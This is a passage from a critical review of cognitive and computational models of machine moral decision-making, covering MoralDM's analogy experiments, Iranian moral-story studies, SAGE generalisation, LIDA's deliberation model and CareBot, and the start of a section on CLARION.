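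In the second test, the rules gave no answer to four dilemmas, and analogy supplied the majority's choice in three of them. One of the four was about Israeli settlements. Dehghani and colleagues explain that the program could not work out that Israelis hold the land sacred, but could still decide by comparing the dilemma with others, such as one about saving a nature preserve. This is an advantage of analogy, because nobody had to add Israeli land to the list of sacred values first. But it is unclear how such a match passed the order-of-magnitude test. If the program found a sacred value only in the preserve case, it should have treated the outcomes as close in that case and as distant in the settlement dilemma.

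The second test is also weaker evidence in two other ways. The language system could not translate 8 of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded these by hand, which brings back the tailorability that the system was meant to reduce. According to the group's *MoralDM* paper, the module compared each dilemma with solved versions of the other 11. The rules could not solve four of the 12, so someone presumably entered those answers. The result therefore supports the claim that analogy can extend a collection of correct decisions, but it is poor evidence for the papers' further idea that the rules can solve enough cases to get the analogy module started.

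A third test examined how the module improves with experience. Dehghani and colleagues built a case library from every possible selection of one to seven of the first test's eight dilemmas, 254 libraries in all. With each library, they ran the module on the dilemmas left out. As the libraries grew, the share of correct answers rose (a correlation of 0.97) and the share of dilemmas with no answer fell (−0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18 percent with one stored case to 25 percent with seven, but this change was not statistically significant.

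The improvement thus came from answering more often. A larger library is more likely to contain a case that scores above 0.45, so the module would answer more dilemmas even if it got no better at telling good analogies from bad ones. The test for wrong answers had little chance of detecting a problem, because it used only one data point for each of the seven library sizes. With seven stored cases there were only eight dilemmas, so 25 percent means two wrong answers.

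Dehghani chose the threshold of 0.45 by trying values from 0.6 down to 0.35 on four dilemmas drawn at random from the test set and keeping the value that worked best. The module's scores are probably somewhat too high because they include those four dilemmas.

The lack of a simple baseline is a much bigger problem. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) used eight dilemmas based on Waldmann and Dieterich's. They said they left out their other dilemmas because the right answer was always "do nothing", and a program could do well on such a set by chance. If "do nothing" is also the right answer to all 12 of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, a program that always does nothing would have scored 12 out of 12, one more than MoralDM.

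It is harder to say how that program would have done on the four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich, because the 2008 papers describe those dilemmas differently. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* says that people chose the option with the lower total utility in all eight dilemmas of the first test, which would make doing nothing correct every time. The *MoralDM* paper describes people choosing between throwing a bomb onto a patio and throwing a guest onto the bomb. No participant faced that choice, because each read only one of the two versions.

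Dehghani and colleagues report that the score of 8 out of 8 is significant at the 0.005 level. They seem to be comparing it with tossing a coin for each dilemma, which would produce that score with a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. Coin tossing is the wrong comparison if nearly all the answers are the same.

Uniform answers make the analogy module's scores in particular less informative. If almost every stored case has the decision "do nothing", the module can copy the decision from nearly any of them and be right, even if the case is a poor analogue. It could still go wrong by matching inaction in the old case with action in the new one, and Dehghani attributes the errors in the first test to invalid mappings. But a fair test of whether the module finds the right precedent needs similar dilemmas with different answers.

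### Moral stories in Iran

Dehghani also investigated whether people themselves use analogies when they make moral choices. In an online survey, 199 Iranians listed the cultural and moral stories that came to mind. Dehghani set aside the religious and political ones, and found that the most popular of the rest all praised sacrifice. Three of them became the basis for experiments:

- Pourya Vali, the greatest wrestler of his time, overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win the prize money and buy a house. He loses on purpose.
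- Hossein, a boy who has sneaked into the army during the Iran–Iraq War, jumps under an enemy tank with a grenade to stop an advance.
- A farmer finds that a landslide has blocked a railway line. He sets fire to his coat and stands in front of the approaching train to warn the driver.

The participants were 364 young Iranians and, for comparison, 48 undergraduates at Northwestern University. They never saw the original stories. For each story they read one altered version that stopped before the decision, and chose between the sacrifice and an alternative that served the main character better.

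Some versions changed only the surface, replacing wrestling with table tennis or the train with a bus. Others changed the structure, so that the wrestler's opponent wants the money to buy his mother expensive clothes, the farmer could become famous and perhaps win a cash prize by risking his life, or the station manager could reroute the train instead. A third type changed both. Each of the first two stories also had a version that altered the sacred value. In one of these, Ali, the wrestler who must decide, is a challenger facing a famous champion.

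If people reason by analogy with a story they know, they should copy its sacrifice when only the surface details have changed, and copy it less often when the structure has changed. People who don't know the story should not show this pattern. The table gives the percentage who chose the sacrifice.

| Story | Participants | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Sacred value changed |
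|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | Iranian | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Wrestler | American | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boy soldier | Iranian | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Boy soldier | American | 33 | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Farmer | Iranian | 83 | 56 | 47 | not used |
| Farmer | American | 46 | 37 | 48 | not used |

The farmer's story fits the prediction best. Among Iranians, the share choosing sacrifice fell from 83 to 56 percent when the structure changed, and to 47 percent when both changed. The differences among Americans were small and not significant. Every Iranian child reads this story in a third-grade schoolbook, so the Iranian participants all knew the same version. Between 87 and 98 percent of them said that the altered version reminded them of it.

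The results from the other two stories are less convincing. Contrary to the prediction, Iranians who read the wrestler's story with changes to both surface and structure chose sacrifice almost as often as those who read it with only a surface change. Dehghani suggests that the new version reminded them of other Iranian stories that also praise sacrifice. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nearly any result could be explained by saying that readers were reminded of some other story. Hardly any Americans thought that the player should lose on purpose in any version, so a change in structure could barely lower that number.

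The boy soldier's story raises a different difficulty, because the structural change lowered the figures for both groups, by 18 percentage points for Iranians and 16 for Americans. In the changed version, the boy's commander can order a strike against the tanks once he hears about them, so there is less need for the boy to die. A reader can see this without knowing any Iranian story. The American drop was not significant, but only about a dozen Americans read each version. Dehghani does report that the two groups' overall patterns of answers differed significantly for all three stories.

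Participants also listed similarities and differences between the version they had read and the story it brought to mind. For the farmer, 80 percent of the Iranians who mentioned structural similarities had chosen sacrifice, compared with 42 percent of those who mentioned structural differences. But they made these lists after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had reached in another way. Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues (2009) published two experiments from this research in *Analogy and moral decision making* and concluded that access to structurally similar stories explains the differences between versions and between the two groups.

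### Simulating the story experiments

To simulate the Iranian participants, Dehghani added the three original stories to MoralDM's memory, including each hero's decision, his intention and the moral value of the act. The program then processed the altered versions. Its rules always selected whatever was best for the main character, because none of them covered this kind of sacrifice.

All the altered versions were similar enough to their originals to pass the threshold, so the result depended on the new test of intention. When only surface details had changed, the hero's intention had the same moral value as in the original. Risking one's life to save people on a bus is morally equivalent to risking it to save people on a train, so the program accepted the analogy and chose sacrifice. When the structure had changed so that the hero intended, for example, to risk his life for fame and money,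 the program rejected the analogy. It then fell back on its rules and chose the self-interested option.

For the American participants, Dehghani removed the stories from memory, and the program always chose the self-interested option.

The simulation would not have worked under the 2008 arrangement, because the rules produced an answer for every version and would have overruled the analogy each time. The two tests on dilemmas had given no reason to let an analogy overrule the rules, since the rules were right whenever they produced an answer, but the stories did give one. The stories were also the main reason for the intention test, which Dehghani describes as especially important for this simulation.

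Dehghani writes that the program matched the Iranian results because it distinguished between the versions. This standard differs from the one used for the dilemmas, where the correct answer was the majority's choice. Most Iranians still chose sacrifice in every version of the wrestler's story, and 56 percent did so in the structurally changed version of the farmer's story. If the program rejected the analogy whenever the structure or the sacred value had changed, as Dehghani describes, it agreed with the majority of Iranians in 6 of the 11 versions and disagreed in 4, the same score as a program that always chose sacrifice. People split evenly on the remaining version.

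The simulation reproduces the direction of the effect, since the program chose sacrifice in the versions where Iranians were most inclined to choose it. But MoralDM can only accept or reject an analogy. To model the percentages better, it would need to let an analogy make a choice more likely without settling it.

### Searching a larger memory

Comparing a new dilemma with every stored case is easy with only seven cases, but SME takes a lot of computation, and a person remembers far more than seven stories. Dehghani acknowledged that exhaustive matching was inefficient and psychologically implausible, and planned to replace it. Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus, of the same research group, did so in 2015.

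MAC/FAC, a model of how people are reminded of past situations, retrieves the earlier cases. Its first stage is a quick search, like SIROCCO's, that selects up to three of the best candidates. SME then compares only these with the new case.

The quick stage responds mainly to surface features, which can be a serious problem for moral dilemmas. A search for cases similar to throwing the bomb onto the patio will probably find throwing a guest onto the bomb, because both have a bomb, a restaurant and nine guests in danger. But most people accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the guest.

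Blass and Forbus solved this by having the program generalise. The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) takes in solved cases one at a time. If a new case is similar enough to something already stored, SAGE merges the two, replacing particular things with abstract ones and recording how often each fact occurs. Suppose it merges three cases in which someone redirects a bomb, a train and a torpedo. Someone redirects a threat in all three, so that fact has a probability of 1, while a restaurant appears in only one and has a probability of 1/3. SME ignores facts below a certain probability, so details such as the restaurant gradually stop influencing the match.

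The eight dilemmas in the test formed four pairs like the two about the bomb. In each pair, acting is acceptable in one dilemma because the death is a side effect of saving more people, and unacceptable in the other because the death is the means of saving them. Each dilemma therefore had three others with the same answer and four with the opposite answer, including the other dilemma in its pair. This is a much fairer test of analogy than the earlier ones, because a program that always chose not to act would get only half of the answers right.

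For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus built libraries from every combination of the other seven. They compared MAC/FAC using generalisations only, individual cases only, and both, with exhaustive matching as a baseline. If a search found no acceptable analogue, the program could search once more without the cases it had rejected.

| Method | Correct with seven stored cases | Needed a second search |
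|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive matching | 100% | Does not apply |
| Generalisations only | 100% | 25% of the time |
| Generalisations and cases | 100% | 25% of the time |
| Cases only | 75% | 35% of the time |

Using generalisations alone worked exactly as well as exhaustive matching at every library size. With one to four stored cases, the choice of method made no significant difference. With five to seven cases, using generalisations alone was significantly more accurate than either of the other two MAC/FAC methods.

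The accuracy of the method that used only individual cases rose to nearly 100 percent with four stored cases, then fell to 75 percent with seven. In a supplement to the paper, Blass and Forbus explain that each search returns at most three cases, and often fewer. Two searches can cover nearly all of a small library. In a larger one, dilemmas with the opposite answer can fill the search results, so the program never retrieves a case that would have helped.

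These scores measure how well the program searches and provide little evidence about moral judgment. Before comparing any cases, the program used rules to work out whether each choice involved a sacred value, whether acting would prevent another harm, and whether the harm caused was a means or a side effect. Each solved case also contained its right answer and a justification. In the case of throwing the bomb onto the patio, the justification includes the statements that the thrower is directly responsible for the harm and that this harm is not the means of preventing the other deaths. In the case of throwing a guest onto the bomb, the justification has the same structure, except that the harm is the means.

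The program then rejected any analogy that contradicted facts it already had. Applying the justification about the guest to the patio dilemma, for example, would imply that the harm was a means, which contradicted what the rules had established. As a result, Blass and Forbus write, the program could only give the right answer or none.

Success therefore depended on whether the program found a case with the same answer as the new dilemma. The supplement confirms that all the methods nearly always succeeded if the library contained at least one such case, and that none could succeed without one. Three of the seven other dilemmas have the same answer, so a library with one case has a 43 percent chance of including one of them. The chance rises to 71 percent with two cases, 89 percent with three, and 97 percent with four. With five or more it is certain, because only four dilemmas have the opposite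 answer. Much of the improvement with experience reflects these odds.

Blass and Forbus suggest that the program followed the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect but forbids it as a means, without anyone stating the principle explicitly. Nobody wrote a rule saying which cases are permissible, but rules had already identified whether harm was a means or a side effect, and every justification included that distinction. The principle is also doubtful as an account of these dilemmas, because the distinction made almost no difference in Waldmann and Dieterich's second experiment. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that recent findings seem to contradict the principle, but use it as the simplest account of the results they simulate.

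They also report that their exhaustive matching outperformed the original MoralDM, which was at most 75 percent accurate, and say that both were tested on the same eight dilemmas. But the original test used four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, while all eight in the new test came from Waldmann and Dieterich, so the change in dilemmas may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary. The experiment is good evidence that generalising can stop misleading surface details from dominating a search, which is an improvement on storing every case separately. They introduced the method to work with a memory of human size, but the largest library holds seven cases, so the experiment does not show whether it can.

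### From moral stories to court cases

Blass (2016), in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, proposed a program that would learn the moral norms of one particular person. A user would teach the program by telling it stories in ordinary language, so researchers would not need to write in a society's values.

After hearing a story, the program would use common sense to infer what the user had left unsaid. If someone drops a brick on a person, it would infer that the person is hurt, and then that the person is unhappy. Blass called this analogical chaining, because each inference comes from an analogy with a small piece of stored knowledge. The program would then collect similar stories from other people and ask the user which ones illustrated the same moral principle. SAGE would generalise over the stories the user chose, and the rest would serve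 as near misses that mark the limits of the principle.

Under the proposed test, the program would predict which actions in each story the user would consider right or wrong. It would have mastered an area of morality once the core facts of its generalisation stopped changing and its predictions consistently matched the user's judgments. This test is harder than agreeing with the majority on a dozen dilemmas, because the program has to predict one person's answers to new stories, and that person can correct it.

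Blass and Forbus first worked on common sense. They introduced the small pieces of knowledge in *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*. In *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning* (2016), they taught these pieces to the program through stories of one to three sentences in simplified English. *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning* combined the two methods. They had planned for the program to learn a user's morals next, but Blass moved into law, and Olson and Forbus later returned to teaching a program norms.

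Blass's 2023 dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*, applies SME and generalisation to Illinois court cases about intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs such as battery. The program, PARALegal, learns general patterns from decided cases and can either apply them to a new case by analogy or convert them into logical rules. *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning*, by Blass and Forbus, also describes this approach. Blass hopes such a system could help people who cannot afford a lawyer find out whether they have a case, but considers replacing judges and lawyers questionable "to the point of undesirable".

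Legal cases also required a change in how the program generalises. In the moral dilemmas, justifications linked each decision to the facts that supported it. The facts of a court case come without such links, so two cases can match well for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Blass and Forbus, in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction*, therefore had the program merge two solved cases only after checking that the match between them could have been used to solve one from the other.

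## How LIDA would deliberate about a moral choice

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), designed by Stan Franklin and his research group at the University of Memphis, models how a mind makes decisions of all kinds, from which drink to have to when to brake. Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and MoralDM, by contrast, begin with a moral problem that someone has already identified and encoded. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe how LIDA could also make moral choices. They argue that many such choices need no special moral faculty, because a mind can decide whether to steal using the same mechanisms it uses to choose a drink.

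If Wallach and colleagues are right, people could make many moral choices without the inborn moral grammar that Hauser and Mikhail propose. They acknowledge that some moral decisions may need extra mechanisms, which they leave for later. They had no program that made moral decisions, so their account describes what such a program would do.

### The global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain what consciousness does. On this theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes, such as recognising a face or recalling a name, which run at the same time and mostly without awareness. Coalitions of these processes compete for attention. The winning coalition enters the global workspace, and the workspace's contents are broadcast to all the other processes. According to Baars, these contents are what the person is conscious of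 at that moment.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) contrasts this arrangement with one in which processes pass information directly to each other in pairs. A shared workspace lets a process respond to information from a source it has no direct connection with. The smell of smoke, for instance, can call up the memory of a fire exit and the thought of a child asleep upstairs. But the workspace can handle only a little information at a time, so something has to determine what gets in.

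Information in LIDA is "conscious" in a functional sense if the whole system can use it. LIDA's designers leave open whether a machine with a global workspace would feel anything.

### One cycle from perception to learning

LIDA turns the theory into a cycle that repeats while an agent (a person, animal or machine) is active. Each cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but cycles can overlap, so a person would go through five to ten every second. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence from neuroscience that fits this rate but call none of it conclusive.

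Suppose Dr. Jones walks into Smith's room and finds him anxious about his condition. The first step is perception, in which detectors for simple features respond to the scene and activate perceptual memory, a network of linked nodes that stand for objects, people, categories, actions and feelings. A node's activation depends on how useful it has been in the past and how relevant it is now. The nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold make up the percept, which here might include Smith, a frightened expression and Dr. Jones's pity.

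The percept then cues memories, perhaps of an earlier patient who broke down at bad news. Small special-purpose programs called codelets combine the percept, these memories and whatever remains from recent cycles into a model of the current situation. All of this happens unconsciously.

The situation model usually contains too much to consider at once. Other codelets, called attention codelets, each look for a particular kind of content and form coalitions around it. One coalition might join Smith's fear to the memory of the earlier patient, while another joins Smith's question to the rule against lying. The coalition with the highest activation wins the competition for attention.

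LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition to the whole system. The main recipient is procedural memory, which holds templates for actions. Each template consists of a context, an action, an expected result and an estimate of how reliably the action produces that result. Templates whose contexts match the broadcast become candidates, and the action selection mechanism chooses one. For example, Dr. Jones might put a hand on Smith's shoulder, and Smith's reaction would become input for a later cycle.

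LIDA also learns with each broadcast, following Baars's view that attention is enough for learning. It freely creates new associations, memories and action templates, which fade unless later experience reinforces them.

### Feelings and values

LIDA represents a value as an association between a feeling and something else, such as a person, an action or a situation, rather than storing values separately, as MoralDM does in its list of sacred values. Each feeling has its own node, which is always positive or always negative, and the node's activation represents the feeling's strength. For example, distress at holding one's breath too long and relief at the next breath have separate nodes.

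Feelings influence a decision at several points. They help a coalition win the competition for attention, and they raise the activation of actions whose contexts include those feelings. They also affect how the agent carries out an action, so an angry person may squeeze a can of soda harder than usual. Stronger feelings increase learning up to a point, beyond which they interfere with it.

An agent that acquires values in this way can acquire bad ones. Wallach and colleagues give the example of negative feelings that attach automatically to people outside the agent's own group. They describe LIDA as morally neutral, since an agent built on it might follow strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs. They are also unsure whether a number that represents a feeling can capture everything that matters about a bodily feeling.

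Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, add that a strong constraint such as the rule against killing can be linked to shame or fear, which makes it hard to override. Even so, LIDA has only degrees of activation, so it can't directly represent a sacred value. A designer could give the rule against killing a very high activation, but a strong enough impulse could still override it.

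### Quick responses and deliberation

Wallach and colleagues distinguish four ways of selecting an action, which they illustrate with driving.

| Way of selecting | Role of consciousness | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | None | Under about 50 milliseconds | Braking when a car cuts in |
| Automatized action | None | Five to ten a second, or faster | Small corrections to the steering |
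| Consciously mediated action | Supplies the information, but the choice is unconscious | Five to ten a second | Turning left at the right junction |
| Volition | The person chooses consciously | Seconds or much longer | Planning a route to the airport |

Most moral behaviour in LIDA would be quick. For example, Dr. Jones consciously sees that Smith is frightened but reaches out without consciously deciding to. This fits Haidt's view that moral judgments are usually sudden feelings. In LIDA, however, deliberation can also change the feelings and habits behind later judgments.

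Deliberation begins when a situation is new, or seems new, and no learned response fits it. This explains why dilemmas make people stop and think, but it leaves out familiar situations that deserve more thought than they get. Someone who has inflated their expense claims for years has a well-practised response, and nothing new makes them reconsider it. LIDA's design allows for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which could make an agent reconsider such habits, but nobody had implemented it.

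LIDA's model of deliberation follows William James, who in 1890 described volition as a contest between ideas that propose, object to or support an action. Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice, then objects that it is too sweet. The person considers a beer instead, but it is too early in the day. They then think that orange juice is more nutritious, and when no further objection arises, they drink the juice.

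In LIDA, attention codelets bring forward proposals, objections and supporting reasons, and each idea must win the competition for attention before it can affect the decision. When a proposal comes to mind, a timer starts. An objection stops and resets the timer, while a supporting reason or a rival proposal restarts it. If the timer runs out, the agent almost always acts on the current proposal, unless an emergency intervenes.

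Such a contest could go on forever, so the design includes three safeguards. A codelet loses activation each time its idea comes to mind. The timer gets shorter with each restart. A metacognitive process could also end a deliberation that had gone on too long by picking an option, but this process did not exist yet.

### Copying Photoshop

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of an employee who has learned to use Photoshop, an expensive program that the company licenses, and is tempted to copy it onto a home computer. The table lists the employee's thoughts in order.

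| What comes to mind | Role | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Photoshop onto the home computer | Proposal | Starts |
| That would be illegal, and stealing | Objection | Stops and resets |
| It would be for work projects, and the company owns the software | Support | Restarts |
| It would also be for personal projects | Objection | Stops and resets |
| Most of the use would be for work | Support | Restarts |

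The first objection depends on a rule, "thou shalt not steal." LIDA stores such rules in its memory for general knowledge, using the same kinds of nodes and links as everything else. When the proposal to copy the software enters the situation model, an existing association between copying and stealing retrieves the rule from memory. An attention codelet combines the rule with the proposal into the thought that copying would be stealing. If this thought wins the competition for attention, it stops the timer.

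An employee who had never connected copying with stealing would not think of this objection. The earlier programs needed a person to encode what was morally relevant in a story, and LIDA needs the agent to have learned it already, so in both cases much of the moral judgment has been made before the modelled decision begins.

Wallach and colleagues end the example with "Etc." and don't say whether the employee copies the software. To work that out from their description of the mechanism, a reader would need values for the activations, how quickly they decline and how long the timer runs.

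Some invented numbers illustrate why these matter. Suppose an idea loses 2 points of activation each time it comes to mind and stops coming to mind once it falls below 4. If the proposal starts at 10 and the objection at 8, and they take turns, the proposal comes to mind four times and the objection three. After its fourth appearance the proposal meets no objection, the timer runs out, and the employee copies the software. If the arguments stay the same but the starting values are swapped, the proposal fades first and the employee doesn't copy the software.

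A reason therefore prevails because it keeps coming to mind, whether or not anyone has answered the reasons against it. The employee never refutes the point about personal projects, which may just stop occurring to them. This is psychologically plausible, since people do wear down their own scruples. It is a worrying way for a machine to make moral decisions, although Wallach and colleagues suggest that future agents based on LIDA might consider more proposals and objections than a person can.

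The shrinking timer also favours action. When little time is left, an objection has less chance to appear, and the agent does whatever has been proposed. Many participants in Ritov and Baron's experiments instead preferred to do nothing. A modeller could reproduce this preference by treating "leave things alone" as a proposal in its own right, but the theory doesn't specify when people would make that proposal.

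### Habits, imagined plans and results

A rule that comes to mind often can turn into a habit. If the employee repeatedly rejects the idea of copying software, LIDA may form a new node for "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", with links to negative feelings. This node can then become part of the percept as soon as an opportunity to copy software arises and keep the proposal from coming to mind at all.

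An agent can also learn to permit an act automatically. Some software licences allow one user to install a program both at work and at home. An agent that has approved this through deliberation at least once, and meets the same situation often enough, could learn to copy the software without deliberating. The same kind of learning could presumably entrench a rationalisation, because it depends on what the agent chose and how often, not on whether the reasoning was sound.

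As an example of a decision that requires planning, Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who has to design a house for a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect has learned routines for placing rooms at different spots on an imagined plan, and others for evaluating each plan by functional, aesthetic and moral criteria. By deliberating, the architect selects a plan before anyone cuts down a tree. In the 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues add that a flawed scenario would cue objections, which might lead to a small change in the next cycle.

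This explains where imagination would take place, but not how the architect should weigh three old oaks against a bigger kitchen. The moral criteria are just part of the architect's learned routines. Wallach and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know whether the approach would scale to complex scenarios.

After the agent acts, an "expectation codelet" looks for differences between the predicted and actual results. These differences reinforce or inhibit the same behaviour in future. Whether this improves an agent morally depends on what it predicted. An employee who copied Photoshop expecting to get away with it, and was not caught, would have no reason to stop. Wallach and colleagues therefore limit their claim about moral development to agents that already take moral considerations into account in their choices and expectations.

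### What was running in 2010

LIDA extends IDA, a complete and running program that found new jobs for United States sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Wallach and colleagues call LIDA a computational model because they had designed each of its modules and most of its processes for implementation. Only parts of it existed as code. The table shows the state of the components that matter most for moral decisions.

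| Component | State in 2010 |
|---|---|
| The cognitive cycle | Partly running |
| Learning to perceive, remember events and act | Designed, with programming at various stages |
| Learning what to attend to | Not yet designed |
| Deliberation through proposals and objections | Implemented in IDA but not in LIDA |
| Metacognition, including the check on overlong deliberation | Not implemented |
| Language | Postponed until the rest of the model was running |
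| Understanding other people's beliefs and intentions | Under study, but not part of LIDA |
| Attention codelets for morally relevant information | Not yet designed |

The 2010 paper says of James's proposers and objectors that "we implemented" them, which could be taken to mean that the Photoshop dialogue had run on a computer. The entry on deliberation therefore relies on a later account by Franklin and Tamas Madl.

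The last entry bears on the paper's main claim. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether codelets that detect morally relevant information would differ from those that search for ordinary facts. If the moral codelets needed special principles, such as a built-in distinction between causing harm and allowing it, the model's attention mechanism would contain part of a moral faculty.

### Does a moral decision need consciousness?

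Wallach and colleagues (2011) use LIDA to argue that consciousness, in the functional sense, plays a part in most if not all moral decisions. They accept that a machine without it could apply rules in many simple situations. In a complex setting, however, an agent has to recognise that a situation is ethically significant, separate what matters from what doesn't, judge whether it knows enough and interpret other people's intentions, all in the time available. The global workspace can bring together the results of the many different processes these tasks involve.

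Wallach and colleagues also report Wallach's hypothesis that consciousness and moral decision making evolved together. In their example, an animal sees a predator in the distance, but neither its instinct to flee nor its instinct to fight takes over. If it keeps paying attention, it may notice that the predator has just eaten and go back to feeding its young. They call this a moral decision in the sense that the animal has to place a value on uncertain information. But earlier in the paper they define a moral choice as one influenced by consideration of its effects on others, and an animal that only wants to avoid being eaten doesn't clearly meet that definition.

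Some research suggests that much moral behaviour results from unconscious judgments, which is an objection to LIDA's account. A reasonable reply is that, in LIDA, a judgment can be unconscious while the information behind it is conscious. This reply doesn't cover alarms and automatized actions, which bypass the conscious broadcast. For example, a driver may swerve to avoid a child before becoming aware of the child. Wallach and colleagues could say that earlier conscious learning shaped the reflex, but that gives consciousness a less direct role.

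The philosopher Steve Torrance raised a different objection in 2008, arguing that only biological organisms can be sentient and that a machine without sentience lacks the empathy that moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues take this view seriously but reply that an agent can respond well to some moral problems without empathy. They concede that if Torrance is right, silicon machines will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", which presumably means working out what others feel without sharing it.

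The argument also relies on a model with the conclusion built in. Franklin's group designed LIDA so that ordinary choices depend on the broadcast, so moral choices do too. The model shows that a workspace could bring moral considerations together. To show that people need one, researchers would have to find that moral decisions get worse in some predictable way when information doesn't reach consciousness, and the paper reports no such experiment.

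### A simulated care robot

Madl and Franklin came closer to a working system in a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). They considered a full ethical theory too hard to implement and proposed restricting a robot to a narrow job instead. The restrictions could apply at four levels:

- The robot's body can limit the harm it does, for example through low speed and strength.
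- Its quick responses can exclude dangerous actions, such as a full swing of the arm, or give rise to a feeling that inhibits them.
- Its deliberation can follow stored rules and try out their consequences in imagination.
- Its metacognition could test the rules themselves, for example against Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow.

Madl and Franklin built part of such a system, called CareBot. It operates in a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medicine. CareBot can fetch things and alert a caregiver if a patient shows no vital signs. It includes restrictions at the first two levels. They had not implemented the third level, and LIDA's software did not support the fourth.

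In Madl and Franklin's example, CareBot has just brought food to one patient's side when another patient calls out. One coalition contains the nearby patient and the goal of delivering the food, and the other contains the call. They write that the first would "presumably" win unless the call were a medical emergency, in which case a special detector would give the call much higher activation. The word "presumably" suggests that they were predicting what the program would do, not reporting what it did. The example is also about which of two useful things to do first, which a hospital's call system could settle with a priority number.

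A harder choice arises if the patient is diabetic and asks for a very sugary dessert. Madl and Franklin suggest adding detectors that respond to high sugar content and activate a feeling of concern, which would lead the robot to contact a caregiver or doctor. If it could not reach anyone, it would have to deliberate about whether to respect the patient's wishes or protect their health. They had not built this extension. LIDA's software could select an action within a single cycle, but it could not yet carry out the deliberation that this moral dilemma requires.

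The proposed feeling of concern is also a crude safeguard. A diabetic patient whose blood sugar has fallen too low may need something sweet at once, and a robot that stopped to ask permission could harm the patient by delaying. The detector would need to respond to the patient's condition as well as the food.

The most practical idea in the chapter is to write "moral tests" before adding each new function, as programmers do with ordinary software. A test simulates a situation and specifies which outcomes are acceptable. If a patient falls, for example, the robot should call for help and check for injuries. Suppose developers later add an action that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If this action takes priority over helping the patient, the test fails and the developers know they have to change the action. Madl and Franklin suggest drawing tests from court cases and from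 collections of bioethics cases published by UNESCO.

They also propose running the tests while the robot is in use and switching it off if it fails one. Switching it off could harm a patient who is waiting for medicine. They report no results from any moral test and no figures on how often CareBot chose well.

### General mechanisms and missing data

LIDA's designers kept developing the model, but mostly in areas other than ethics. By 2016, some seventy-five published papers described it, according to *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* by Franklin, Madl and colleagues. The research group's publication list, CCRG's *Papers*, runs to 2023. Its only titles about ethics are a book chapter from 2008, the 2010 and 2011 papers and the chapter on CareBot. Later titles concern learning, motivation, spatial memory and the self. The University of Memphis archive of CCRG papers also has nothing newer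 than 2023. Franklin died that year, according to the dedication of a dissertation by his student Kugele (2023).

Work on language models has put LIDA's ideas to some new uses, though not in ethics. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Romero and colleagues have proposed a language-model agent inspired by LIDA. The paper itself applies competition and broadcast to health monitoring, as engineering rather than as a theory of the mind. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a language model actually computes through a global workspace.

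None of the 2010, 2011 and 2015 publications compares LIDA's moral choices with people's. The group did use human data in other work, such as Madl and Franklin's 2012 LIDA model of the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Bretz and Sun later compared CLARION's moral judgments with human answers, so such a test is possible for a cognitive architecture.

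Weak testing is common in this field, however. A bachelor's thesis, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), reviewed nine systems that used cognitive architectures or similar designs for moral reasoning. None used a standard benchmark, and several of the studies described no formal validation. All three systems meant to model human reasoning did draw on human evidence, two of them through direct numerical comparisons. No architecture appeared in more than one of the nine studies, even though Hajdas had searched for LIDA by name.

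The claim that general mechanisms suffice is parsimonious, and Wallach and colleagues explain coherently how such mechanisms could produce both a quick moral response and a long inner argument. But the account is so flexible that matching a few moral judgments would hardly test it. Whether most people refuse or agree to push a man in front of a trolley, a modeller can match the result by adjusting the strength of the negative feeling attached to pushing.

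A better test would start with ordinary choices, such as which drink to have, and use them to estimate how quickly objections fade and how long the timer runs. Researchers could then keep those values fixed and predict how long people deliberate about copying software, how time pressure affects them and how often they give in. Accurate predictions would be evidence that moral choice uses the same machinery as ordinary choice. If researchers had to change the values whenever a choice became moral, that would strengthen the case for something special about morality.

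## How CLARION derives moral judgments from motives

CLARION is a cognitive architecture that Ron Sun developed at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It starts from a list of basic motives that everyone shares, such as hunger, the wish to belong and a concern for fairness, whereas in LIDA a feeling can become attached to almost anything an agent encounters. In CLARION, a person's moral judgment depends on which motives a situation arouses and how strongly that person feels them. Sun (2013) argued in *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* that this approach could connect moral judgment with the rest of cognition.

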